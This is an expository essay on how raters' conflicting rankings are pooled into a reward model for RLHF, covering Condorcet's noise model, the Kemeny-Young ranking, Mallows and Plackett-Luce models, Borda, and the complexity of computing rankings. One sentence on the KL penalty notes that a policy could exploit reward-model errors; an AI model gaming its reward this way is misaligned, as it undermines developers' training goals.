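# Pooling raters' rankings by maximum likelihood: Kemeny-Young and Plackett-Luce as bases for a reward model

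## How does human feedback become a training signal, and what does maximum likelihood add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent, but its answers can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer, but most people can pick the one they prefer from two. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

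The people who compare answers (raters) often disagree, but the reward model still has to give each answer one score. Voting theorists and statisticians have worked on pooling conflicting judgments since the eighteenth century, and two of their methods are based on maximum likelihood. The Kemeny-Young ranking is the order that conflicts least with the raters' own orders, while the Plackett-Luce model gives every answer a numerical score. Developers already use the two-answer case of Plackett-Luce, known as the Bradley-Terry model, to train language models, but it is less clear that they should prefer it when raters disagree.

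### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers usually first fine-tune the language model on good answers written by people. The model then generates several responses to each prompt, and raters compare or rank them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the other response.

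The developer fits a reward model to many such records. The model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. The developer usually builds it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that has one output. In a model such as LLaMA 7B, the prompt and response together become a list of 4,096 numbers, which the new layer reduces to one. Training adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than the responses they beat.

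In the last stage the reward model steers the language model, which researchers at this point call the policy and write as π. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the fine-tuned model π_base. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to chase its scores would exploit its mistakes. A larger β weakens the penalty.

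In the ideal case where training can reach it, the exact solution to this objective makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r). Suppose two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.5. In the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the reward gap, about 62 raters in 100 would prefer the higher-reward response. With β = 10, the trained model produces that response about 148 times as often as the other. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling errors which look minor in the reward model can grow during policy optimisation.

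In practice, developers repeat the process many times, collecting new preference data and training new reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Some skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation. This method still pools raters' preferences, because the comparisons come from many people and shape one model.

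### Where many judgments become one number

The function r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a response y as inputs, but not the rater. If ten raters compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first, the training data holds seven records favoring the first and three favoring the second. The reward model can't give a response different scores for different raters, so fitting produces one score for each response. This seemingly ordinary statistical estimate therefore pools the raters' preferences.

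Developers sometimes pool raters' judgments before training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard to take a majority vote among the raters and train only on the winner. A seven-to-three split then produces the same record as a unanimous vote of ten. When raters rank several responses, developers often convert each ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies, so a ranking of three responses becomes three records.

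OpenAI has collected full rankings from a large crowd. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might disagree about the ideal answer. The company used the results to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and not to fit a reward model. In a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) produced one crowd ranking per prompt by averaging the positions that raters gave each response. They argue that no single way of aggregating preferences is correct, and that when raters disagree, any single score builds in a particular compromise.

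### Likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a principle for choosing that compromise. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data already in hand. Take a coin that lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and let θ be its unknown chance of heads. The probability of the observed sequence is

L(θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

For a fair coin this comes to about 0.00098, and for θ = 0.7 to about 0.00222, more than twice as much. The likelihood is highest where the slope of its logarithm, 7 ln θ + 3 ln(1 − θ), is zero. This happens when 7/θ = 3/(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.7. This value is the maximum likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed tosses most probable.

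The same arithmetic applies to the seven-to-three split among raters. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those ten records alone would set the score gap at ln(7/3), about 0.85, because the logistic function equals 0.7 at that gap. Reward-model training fits scores to the whole dataset at once by minimizing a loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate a true order. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, supposes that one of two options, a or b, is better, and that each of three raters independently identifies it with probability 2/3. Two raters choose a and one chooses b. If a is better, the probability of those three answers is (2/3)² · (1/3) = 4/27. If b is better, it is (2/3) · (1/3)² = 2/27. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore a, because the answers are twice as likely if a is better. Calculating the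 probability that a is better also requires a starting belief. If a and b were equally plausible at the start, that probability is 2/3.

Grossi's calculation needed a noise model, which gives the probability of each set of answers given the truth. Once the model is chosen, pooling becomes a calculation, and a different model can give a different winner from the same data. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, show that every noise model yields a voting rule, but some familiar voting rules correspond to no noise model in which raters err independently and with the same error probabilities.

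Suppose a method returns the same outcome for two separate groups of raters. If the raters are independent, the likelihood of the combined data is the product of the two groups' likelihoods, so an outcome that maximises both likelihoods also maximises their product. A method that changes its answer when the groups merge therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator. The Bucklin rule, which ranks candidates by how far down the ballots one must read before a majority has listed them, fails this test.

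Conitzer and Sandholm show that without the requirement of independence, any voting rule counts as maximum likelihood, because one can assign probability zero to all data on which the rule would give the wrong answer. So I think calling a rule "maximum likelihood" is not, on its own, a reason to use it.

 What the method adds is an explicit assumption about how raters err, which a critic can then dispute.

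### Error or real difference

In the coin example, there is a fact about the coin. Whether there is a comparable fact about responses depends on why raters disagree, and Conitzer and Sandholm describe two views. In the first, some candidates are better than others in an absolute sense before anybody votes, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. In the second, preferences are idiosyncratic, and voting is meant to find a good compromise between them.

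The question about South Africa's president fits the idea of a shared truth. A rater who preferred "Jacob Zuma" after Ramaphosa had taken office would have made a mistake, and more raters would help correct it. If each rater is right with probability 2/3, a majority of three is right with probability 20/27, about 74%, and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. But if 55% of raters like short answers and 45% like long ones, asking more people gives a more precise estimate of that split without showing that the 45% are wrong.

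Zhang and colleagues looked at which kind of disagreement raters actually produce. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four raters for each, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters. After they set aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, raters still disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The authors then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. (One case could have several causes.)

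The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small and the people sorting them agreed only moderately on the causes. Still, the shares would have to be very far off for most of this disagreement to be mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites older research on text labelling that also traces disagreement to ambiguity and differences in values, as well as to error. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some raters have no settled preference about the responses they are shown, in which case their answers carry no signal for any method to recover.

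The Kemeny-Young ranking and the Plackett-Luce model both assume a truth shared by all raters, which is an order of the responses for Kemeny-Young and a set of scores for Plackett-Luce. The noise around those scores can be read as variation in taste without changing the formulas, but the scores themselves are still the same for every rater. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods make the same kind of assumption, since they suppose a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect up to noise.

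### Three criticisms of Condorcet's model

*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) makes a compact case for scores over orders. The paper is about voting and pooling users' opinions, not language models. It begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who in 1785 treated votes as noisy reports of a true ranking. In his model, a voter agrees with the true ranking of any two alternatives with probability p, greater than one half, and the Kemeny-Young ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate. Azari Soufiani and colleagues raise three objections.

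- **Strength.** The same p applies to every pair. A rater is as likely to misjudge a correct answer against a dangerous one as to misjudge two near-paraphrases, so the model ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another.
- **Cycles.** The model treats each pairwise comparison as a separate draw, so one rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With three responses and p = 2/3, this or the reverse cycle comes up with probability 2/9.
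- **Computation.** Finding the winner under Kemeny's rule is complete for a complexity class known as Θ₂ᵖ, which makes it at least as hard as the problems in NP. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

An alternative is the random utility model, in which each response has a fixed score. The rater perceives each score with some random noise added and ranks the responses by these noisy scores. A ranking made this way cannot contain a cycle, and the distance between two scores can represent how strongly one response is preferred to the other. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is the Plackett-Luce model, whose likelihood has a simple formula that a computer can maximise efficiently.

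Each of these advantages needs checking against what a reward model has to do. For instance, the distance between two fitted scores may or may not measure how much raters care about the difference, and a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even if the model assumes that no single rater's are.

### Twenty-three raters

Conitzer and colleagues give a small example of such a group, in which 23 raters rank three responses (A, B and C) to one prompt as follows.

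| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Every rater has a consistent order. Counting the pairs gives:

| Pair | Raters for the first | Raters for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 | 11 |
| B against C | 13 | 10 |
| C against A | 15 | 8 |

Raters' preferences form a majority cycle when a majority prefers response A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Conitzer and colleagues use a set of ballots with this cycle to show that three well-known voting rules return three different rankings from the same ballots. A reward model has to give each response a single number, and any three different numbers produce a ranking that contradicts at least one of these majorities.

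## What did Condorcet assume, and why does the assumption lead to the Kemeny-Young ranking?

Condorcet's 1785 book applied probability theory to majority decisions. Restated for model responses, his assumptions are that the responses have a true order from best to worst, and that each rater compares every pair and puts the better response first with probability p. This probability is greater than one half and is the same for every rater and every pair. He also assumed that all the judgments are independent, so a mistake on one pair does not change the probability of a mistake on any other.

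With two responses, the maximum-likelihood choice is the one the majority prefers. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of 100 people who are each right 60% of the time. If 55 choose a and 45 choose b, that split is about 58 times as likely when a is better as when b is, because (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58.

### From agreements to distances

With three or more responses, the hypotheses are whole orders. Let σ be a candidate order of m responses. If n raters each judge every pair, they make M = n · m(m − 1)/2 judgments, and s(σ) of these agree with σ. If σ is the true order, each agreement had probability p and each disagreement had probability 1 − p. Because the judgments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

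L(σ) = p^s(σ) · (1 − p)^(M − s(σ)).

The logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L(σ) = M · ln(1 − p) + s(σ) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The term M · ln(1 − p) is the same for every order, and the factor ln(p/(1 − p)) is positive because p is greater than one half. So the most likely order is the one with the most agreements, which is also the one with the fewest disagreements because M is fixed.

When a rater's judgments form a ranking, the Kendall tau distance between that ranking and σ is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The Kemeny-Young ranking is the order σ that minimises the sum of these distances over all raters.

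The value of p affects how decisively an order wins, but not which order wins. Each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.9. A developer can therefore find the order without knowing how reliable the raters are, as long as they are equally reliable. Young shows that if they are not, each rater's judgments should be weighted by ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is that rater's chance of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

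These weights are hard to use when there are no known correct answers to check raters against. A developer might estimate a rater's reliability from how often they agree with the others, but where the disagreement comes from taste, this would give minority tastes less weight. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia) raises a related problem with fitting one model to many people's comparisons. Such a model is usually motivated as a description of one person who perceives quality imprecisely, and pooling assumes that it can also describe a whole group.

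### The order for the twenty-three raters

The 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle made 69 pairwise judgments about responses A, B and C. The order B, C, A agrees with 39 of these judgments, since 13 raters put B above C, 15 put C above A and 11 put B above A. We count agreements for the other orders in the same way. The last column gives the probability of each order at p = 0.6, assuming all six were equally likely beforehand.

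| Order | Agreements | Disagreements | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 39 | 30 | 52.3% |
| C, A, B | 37 | 32 | 23.2% |
| C, B, A | 36 | 33 | 15.5% |
| A, B, C | 33 | 36 | 4.6% |
| B, A, C | 32 | 37 | 3.1% |
| A, C, B | 30 | 39 | 1.4% |

The Kemeny-Young ranking is B, C, A. It has two more agreements than C, A, B, so at p = 0.6 it is 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely. At p = 0.9 it would be 81 times as likely.

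When the majorities among three responses form a cycle, Condorcet's shortcut is to drop the majority with the smallest margin and read the order off the other two. Here the majority for A over B is the narrowest, at 12 to 11, and dropping it leaves B above C and C above A. Condorcet's own example had 60 voters, who preferred a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Dropping a over b gives the ranking b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes.

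Young writes that Condorcet seems to have become confused about cases with more than three options and did not reach the right answer. Young solved the general case two centuries later by showing that the most likely order is the one picked by a rule the mathematician John Kemeny had proposed in 1959 for a different reason. Finding this order by hand is easy with three responses, which have only six possible orders, but ten responses have more than 3.6 million.

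### Raters who contradict themselves

Condorcet's model also allows a single rater's judgments to form a cycle. If the true order is A, B, C, a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made one mistake, and a rater with the reverse cycle has made two. The chance that a rater's judgments form either cycle is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p), or 24% at p = 0.6.

The problem gets worse with more responses. With four, as in OpenAI's collective alignment study, about 60% of raters would contradict themselves at least once at p = 0.6. A person who submits a ranking can't contradict themselves, so the model assigns much of its probability to data that a ranking task never produces.

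The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, removes the impossible answers. One can picture a rater who judges every pair independently, throws all the answers away if they contain a cycle, and starts again until they form a ranking. The probability of a ranking r is then

P(r | σ) = φ^d(r, σ) / Z, with φ = (1 − p)/p,

where d is the Kendall tau distance and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all rankings add up to one. At p = 0.6 and with three responses, a rater reports the true order with probability 27/95, each of the two orders at distance one with probability 18/95, each of the two at distance two with probability 12/95, and the complete reversal with probability 8/95.

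Z depends on φ and on the number of responses, but not on which order is true, because relabelling the responses leaves the distances unchanged. It therefore scales every candidate order's likelihood equally, and the most likely order is still the Kemeny-Young ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm note in a footnote that cyclic answers do not affect the maximum likelihood approach. Condorcet's model does permit cycles, as the objection says, but this is not a reason to reject the ranking.

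Conditioning on a proper ranking also changes the error rates slightly. At p = 0.6, a Mallows rater puts A above B with probability 57/95, or 0.6, but puts A above C with probability 63/95, about 0.66, because raters in this model make fewer mistakes about responses that are further apart in the true order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that one p applies to every pair. That is true of Condorcet's version, but in the Mallows version it is true only of neighbouring responses. Even the Mallows version doesn't measure strength of preference, since the error rate depends on the responses' positions and not on how much better one is than the other. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a further extension in which p grows with the distance between two responses in the true order, which can lead to a different ranking.

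The Mallows model can also be checked against data. If B, C, A is the true order, the value of φ that best fits the 23 rankings is about 0.81. At that value, about eight raters should have submitted one of the two orders that differ from B, C, A by a single swap. Only two did, while twelve submitted orders that were further away. Twenty-three rankings are too few to reject the model, and the example was built to produce a cycle. But a developer with thousands of rankings could run the same check, and a shortage of rankings one swap away from the assumed true order would suggest that the raters have different orders in mind rather than noisy versions of the same one.

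### The most likely best response

*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) shows that a response which beats every other by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best, although Condorcet believed it was. The most likely order and the most likely best response are different estimates, so the response at the top of that order may not be the one most likely to be best.

The probability that a response is best is the sum of the probabilities of the orders that rank it first. We again assume that all six orders were equally plausible beforehand, and write x for p/(1 − p). The orders that start with B have 39 and 32 agreements, so B's weight is x³⁹ + x³². C's weight is x³⁷ + x³⁶, and A's is x³³ + x³⁰. C is therefore more likely than B to be best when x⁵ < x² + 1, which holds for x below about 1.194, or p below about 0.544.

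| | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.52 | 25.6% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| p = 0.6 | 5.9% | 55.3% | 38.7% |

At p = 0.52 the most likely order is still B, C, A, with a probability of 23%. But C is more likely than B to be first, because both orders that start with C fit the data fairly well, while the other order that starts with B fits poorly.

C is also the Borda winner, meaning the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. It wins 25 out of 46, against 24 for B and 20 for A. When p is barely above one half, x is barely above 1, and the response with the largest sum of powers of x is the one with the largest sum of exponents. The exponents add up to 73 for C, 71 for B and 63 for A. Each total counts the top response's wins twice, once for each order of the other two responses, and adds 23 for the comparisons between those two, whichever way they went.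 The most likely best response is therefore the one with the most wins. As p approaches 1, the single order with the most agreements outweighs all the others, and its top response is the most likely best.

The same calculation contradicts Condorcet's claim in an example he used against Borda. Eighty-one voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter comes first in the Kemeny-Young ranking. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, which gives him 109 votes across his two comparisons to Peter's 101. For p below about 0.515, Paul is more likely than Peter to be the best candidate.

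The value of p therefore affects which response is most likely to be best, even though it did not affect the order. For the 23 raters, 39 of 69 judgments agree with B, C, A, so the estimate of p is about 0.565 if the judgments are independent. Fitting the Mallows model gives about 0.554. Both values are just on B's side of the threshold, but with so few judgments either could easily be off by 0.05, so we can't tell from these data whether B or C is more likely to be best. Policy optimisation moves a language model's probability towards the responses with the highest rewards, so a mistake about which response is best will usually do more harm than a mistake in the order of the bad ones.

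### The ranking as a compromise

When raters disagree because they value different things, there may be no true order to estimate. The Kemeny-Young ranking still has the meaning Kemeny intended. He treated the submitted rankings as data points and looked for the order that best represents them, measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The order with the smallest total distance to the submitted rankings is a median of them. Minimising the total squared distance instead gives a kind of mean, and Kemeny left open which was better.

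Young argues for the median with an example of 41 people, in which 21 rank a, b, c, 5 rank b, c, a, 4 rank c, a, b and 11 rank c, b, a. The median is a, b, c, the order a majority submitted. The mean is b, a, c, because squaring the distances gives extra weight to the 11 people at the opposite extreme, who pull b above a even though their favourite is c. Someone who wants a dissatisfied minority to count for more might prefer the mean for this reason, so I would not call the argument decisive. It does establish that when a majority agrees on a complete order, Kemeny-Young returns that order, however far away the minority is.

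A different defence starts from properties that a rule should have. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, consider rules that take rankings and return an order, or several if there is a tie. They ask for three properties:

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all responses alike.
- **Consistency.** If two separate groups of raters arrive at the same order, the merged group arrives at it too.
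- **The Condorcet property.** If a majority prefers A to B, the rule never places B directly above A. If A and B are tied and adjacent, swapping them gives an equally good order.

Kemeny's rule has all three properties, and Young and Levenglick prove that it is essentially the only rule that does. It is consistent because the total distance for two groups combined is the sum of their separate totals, so an order that minimises both totals also minimises the sum. It has the Condorcet property because, if an order placed B directly above A when a majority preferred A, swapping them would increase the number of agreements without changing the order of any other pair.

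Their theorem concerns rules that return whole orders. For rules that return only a winner, they prove that consistency and Condorcet's principle are incompatible. To illustrate this with the 23 raters, suppose each of their rankings appears twice, making a group of 46 whose Kemeny-Young ranking is again B, C, A. In a separate group of 15, eight raters rank B, A, C and seven rank A, B, C, so B comes first there as well. In the merged group of 61, A beats both B and C by 31 to 30. The Kemeny-Young ranking is now A, B, C, so A comes first even though B came first in each group. The rule for orders remains consistent because the two groups had different orders to begin with.

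*Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) calls this one of two main arguments against Condorcet's principle. The other is the economist Hervé Moulin's no-show paradox. Under any rule that always picks the majority winner, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by not voting.

Young gives another set of properties that singles out the same rule. The most interesting is local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that responses next to each other in the final order keep their relative order when all the others are removed. This is useful for human feedback, where the set of responses is whatever the model happened to generate. Adding a few terrible responses that rank last, for instance, cannot change the order of the rest. The guarantee does not cover responses separated by others in the final order. If that order is B, C, A, removing C puts A ahead of B, because A beats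 B by 12 to 11.

### Other voting rules and their noise models

Condorcet derived a voting rule from a noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm instead start with several common voting rules and, for each one, look for a noise model under which it gives the maximum likelihood estimate, assuming that raters err independently and with the same error probabilities. They treat estimating the best response and estimating the full order as separate problems.

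| Voting rule | How it orders the responses | Estimator of the best response? | Estimator of the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda | By total points for the positions that raters give them | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | By repeatedly removing the response with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | By how far down the rankings a majority has listed them | No | No |
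| Copeland | By pairwise majorities won minus majorities lost | No | No |
| Maximin | By their worst pairwise result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | By accepting majorities from the largest down, skipping any that contradict earlier ones | No | No |

Their negative results come from merging two groups that give the same result and checking whether the merged group gives it too. The single transferable vote fails this test for the best response but passes it for the whole order. Suppose that in a group of 13 raters, six rank B, A, C, four rank A, B, C and three rank C, A, B. C is eliminated first, its three votes go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. A also wins in a second group of 13 with B and C swapped. But in the merged group A has eight first places, while B and C have nine each, so A is eliminated first. The rule therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator of the best response. It passes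 the test as an estimator of the order because two groups that agree on the whole order also agree on which response to remove at every step.

The Kemeny-Young ranking is not in their table, but the same test applies to it. It puts B first for the group of 46 raters and for the group of 15, but A first when the groups are merged. So although the Kemeny-Young ranking is the most likely order under Condorcet's model, its top response is not the maximum likelihood estimate of the best response under any noise model that meets these requirements, and changing p or the error rates would not fix this.

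Conitzer and Sandholm derive the Borda rule as an estimator of the best response from a noise model in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the best response. With three responses, a rater then puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Multiplying the probabilities of all the raters' rankings gives each response a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to its total points, so the response with the most points is the most likely to be the best. For the 23 raters, C has 25 points and B has 24, so C is twice as likely as B to be the best.

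This model also implies that, once a rater has placed the best response, the order of the others is random. Raters would know something about which response is best but could not tell a decent response from a terrible one. That is hard to believe of people who read the responses, and Condorcet's model, in which raters judge every pair with some skill, is more plausible in this respect. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are, and suggest that one can repair an unreasonable model and see which voting rule results.

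Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that assuming a true order may be fundamentally flawed where people have legitimate differences of opinion, such as in AI alignment. They also object that the statistical approach rules out many voting rules with desirable properties merely because no noise model leads to them. They instead propose splitting the raters at random into two groups, applying several rules to both, and keeping the rule whose two results are closest in Kendall tau distance. In experiments on data generated from known noise models, this procedure selected the maximum likelihood estimator where possible. It makes the outcome depend less on which raters take part, though a rule that always sided with the same 55% would also do well on this measure.

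## How hard is the Kemeny-Young ranking to compute, and does that matter for human feedback?

The Kemeny-Young ranking of m responses is one of m! possible orders, which is 24 for four responses, 362,880 for nine and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all for twenty responses. Azari Soufiani and colleagues cite this difficulty as a drawback of Condorcet's approach and use random utility models instead. For many of these, including Plackett-Luce, the log-likelihood is concave, so a computer can find the best scores without getting stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best overall. How much the difficulty matters for human feedback depends on how many responses one ranking has to cover, and on whether the developer needs a ranking or a trained scoring function.

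### Breaking cycles at the lowest cost

Having more raters adds little computation, because a program reads the rankings only once, to count how many raters put each response above each other response. After that it needs only those counts.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes the remaining problem as one about a graph. Each response is a point, and each majority is an arrow from the preferred response to the other, with the majority's margin as its weight. For the 23 raters, the arrow from A to B has weight 1, the arrow from B to C has weight 3, and the arrow from C to A has weight 7. For any order of the responses,

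total disagreements = sum of all minority votes + sum of the margins of the majorities the order contradicts.

The first sum is 11 + 10 + 8 = 29 for every order. The order B, C, A contradicts only the majority for A over B, which adds 1, for a total of 30 disagreements. The order C, A, B contradicts the majority for B over C, which adds 3, for a total of 32.

Finding the Kemeny-Young ranking therefore means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem. With a single cycle, the answer is the arrow with the smallest weight, as in Condorcet's shortcut. With many responses, cycles overlap, and reversing one arrow with a fairly large weight may break several of them. A method that deals with each cycle separately can miss this.

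### What the hardness results mean

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding the Kemeny-Young ranking is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes". "Does any order have at most 30 disagreements?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed order by counting its disagreements. A fast method for all cases of an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

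The problem is hard even with only three raters, though it is easy with two, because either rater's own ranking is optimal. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, showed that it is hard with four rankings and asked whether it is hard with three. Hard cases are more difficult to construct with an odd number of raters, because a majority always prefers one response in each pair. The question stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved that three rankings are enough. The proof uses a construction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours, building on its own earlier construction for five rankings. A version of the proof in the proof language Lean confirms the result. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same result independently.

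Finding the winner, the response at the top of a Kemeny-Young ranking, is harder in a technical sense. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that this problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is as hard as any other problem in that class. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. To test whether B wins, the batch would contain two questions for each number k: whether any order has at most k disagreements, and whether any order with B on top does. B wins if the smallest k with a "yes" is the same for both questions. For the 23 raters, it is 30 in both cases, while the best order with C on top has 32 disagreements.

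Someone given a finished ranking may not be able to check it either. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. Finding one better ranking proves that it is not optimal, but there is no known short proof, in general, that a ranking is optimal. If a developer published a Kemeny-Young ranking of a very long list, outsiders might have to trust the computation.

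All these results concern the worst case as the number of responses grows, so they do not apply to a fixed small number of responses. Some large cases are easy too. Madarasi shows that when more than two-thirds of the raters agree on every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle and the ranking can be read directly from them. Any one rater's ranking can agree with at most two of the three pairwise preferences in a three-way cycle, so the three majorities can't all exceed two-thirds.

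### Exact answers without trying every order

A computer can avoid most of the m! orders by building the ranking up from smaller sets of responses, a technique called dynamic programming. Let n(x, y) be the number of raters who put x above y, and let best(S) be the fewest disagreements possible among the responses in a set S. Some response x has to come last in S, and each rater who put x above another member of S then disagrees with the order on that pair. So

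best(S) = the minimum, over x in S, of best(S without x) + the sum of n(x, y) over the other y in S.

Among the 23 raters, the best order of A and B has 11 disagreements, the best order of B and C has 10, and the best order of A and C has 8. Putting a response last adds the number of raters who preferred it to each of the other two. The total is 10 + 12 + 8 = 30 with A last, 8 + 11 + 13 = 32 with B last, and 11 + 15 + 10 = 36 with C last. The minimum is 30, for the order B, C, A.

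The method needs one result for each of the 2ᵐ sets, and the work grows as 2ᵐ times a polynomial in m. Twenty responses take about ten million steps, which a computer finishes in seconds. Thirty responses have over a billion sets, so memory becomes a problem. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) combines an algorithm for small numbers of candidates with another whose time grows as about 1.51ᵏ, where k is the number of disagreements in the optimal ranking. It reports that the combination should handle real cases with up to 30 candidates. The second algorithm is useful only when the raters nearly agree. For the 23 raters, k is 30 and 1.51³⁰ is more than 200,000, even though there are only six orders to check.

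Integer programming can handle more responses. For every pair of responses a and b, a variable x_ab equals 1 if a comes before b and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises total disagreements subject to x_ab + x_ba = 1 for every pair and, to exclude cycles, x_ab + x_bc + x_ca ≥ 1 for every three responses. One hundred responses need 323,400 of these cycle constraints.

In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila (2011) ran 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 datasets, including ski races and the results of 37 web searches, each with around 300 items to rank. Their integer program found the optimum every time. It took about 20 seconds on eight processor cores for one of the hardest simulated datasets, which had 50 items and 100 almost random rankings.

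Newer methods shrink the problem before the solver starts. If the responses split into two groups, and every member of the first beats every member of the second by a majority, then the whole first group comes first in every Kemeny-Young ranking. Otherwise some member of the second group would sit directly above a member of the first, and swapping them would reduce the disagreements. A program can therefore rank the two groups separately. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) adds a rule that fixes the order of many more pairs in advance.

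The tests covered about 5,300 real datasets with at least 20 items each. On a laptop, the solver finished all but four within the 300-second limit. It averaged about 3.5 seconds, including preparation, on the group with the largest and most scattered rankings (321 to 1,080 items). A commercial solver without the extra rule became slow and unpredictable from about 100 items.

### Approximate answers

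Faster methods do not guarantee the best order. The pivot algorithm of Ailon, Charikar and Newman works like the sorting method quicksort. It picks a response at random, puts every response that beats it by a majority before it and the others after, and repeats within each part. For the 23 raters, picking C gives the optimal order B, C, A, with 30 disagreements. Picking A gives C, A, B with 32, and picking B gives A, B, C with 36. The average is about 32.7.

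Many of these methods have a proven limit on how bad their results can be. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved one for ordering items by their total share of pairwise wins, which amounts to ordering by Borda score. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) lists others. *How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) presents the method with the strongest guarantee. It can get as close to the optimum as the user likes in polynomial time, but it is too slow to be practical.

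| Method | Most disagreements, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| Order by Borda score | 5 |
| Order by number of majorities won (Copeland) | 4 |
| Minimise the total difference in positions (footrule) | 2 |
| Random pivot | 2, on average |
| Better of random pivot and a random rater's ranking | 11/7, on average |
| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy | 1 + ε, for any chosen ε above 0 |

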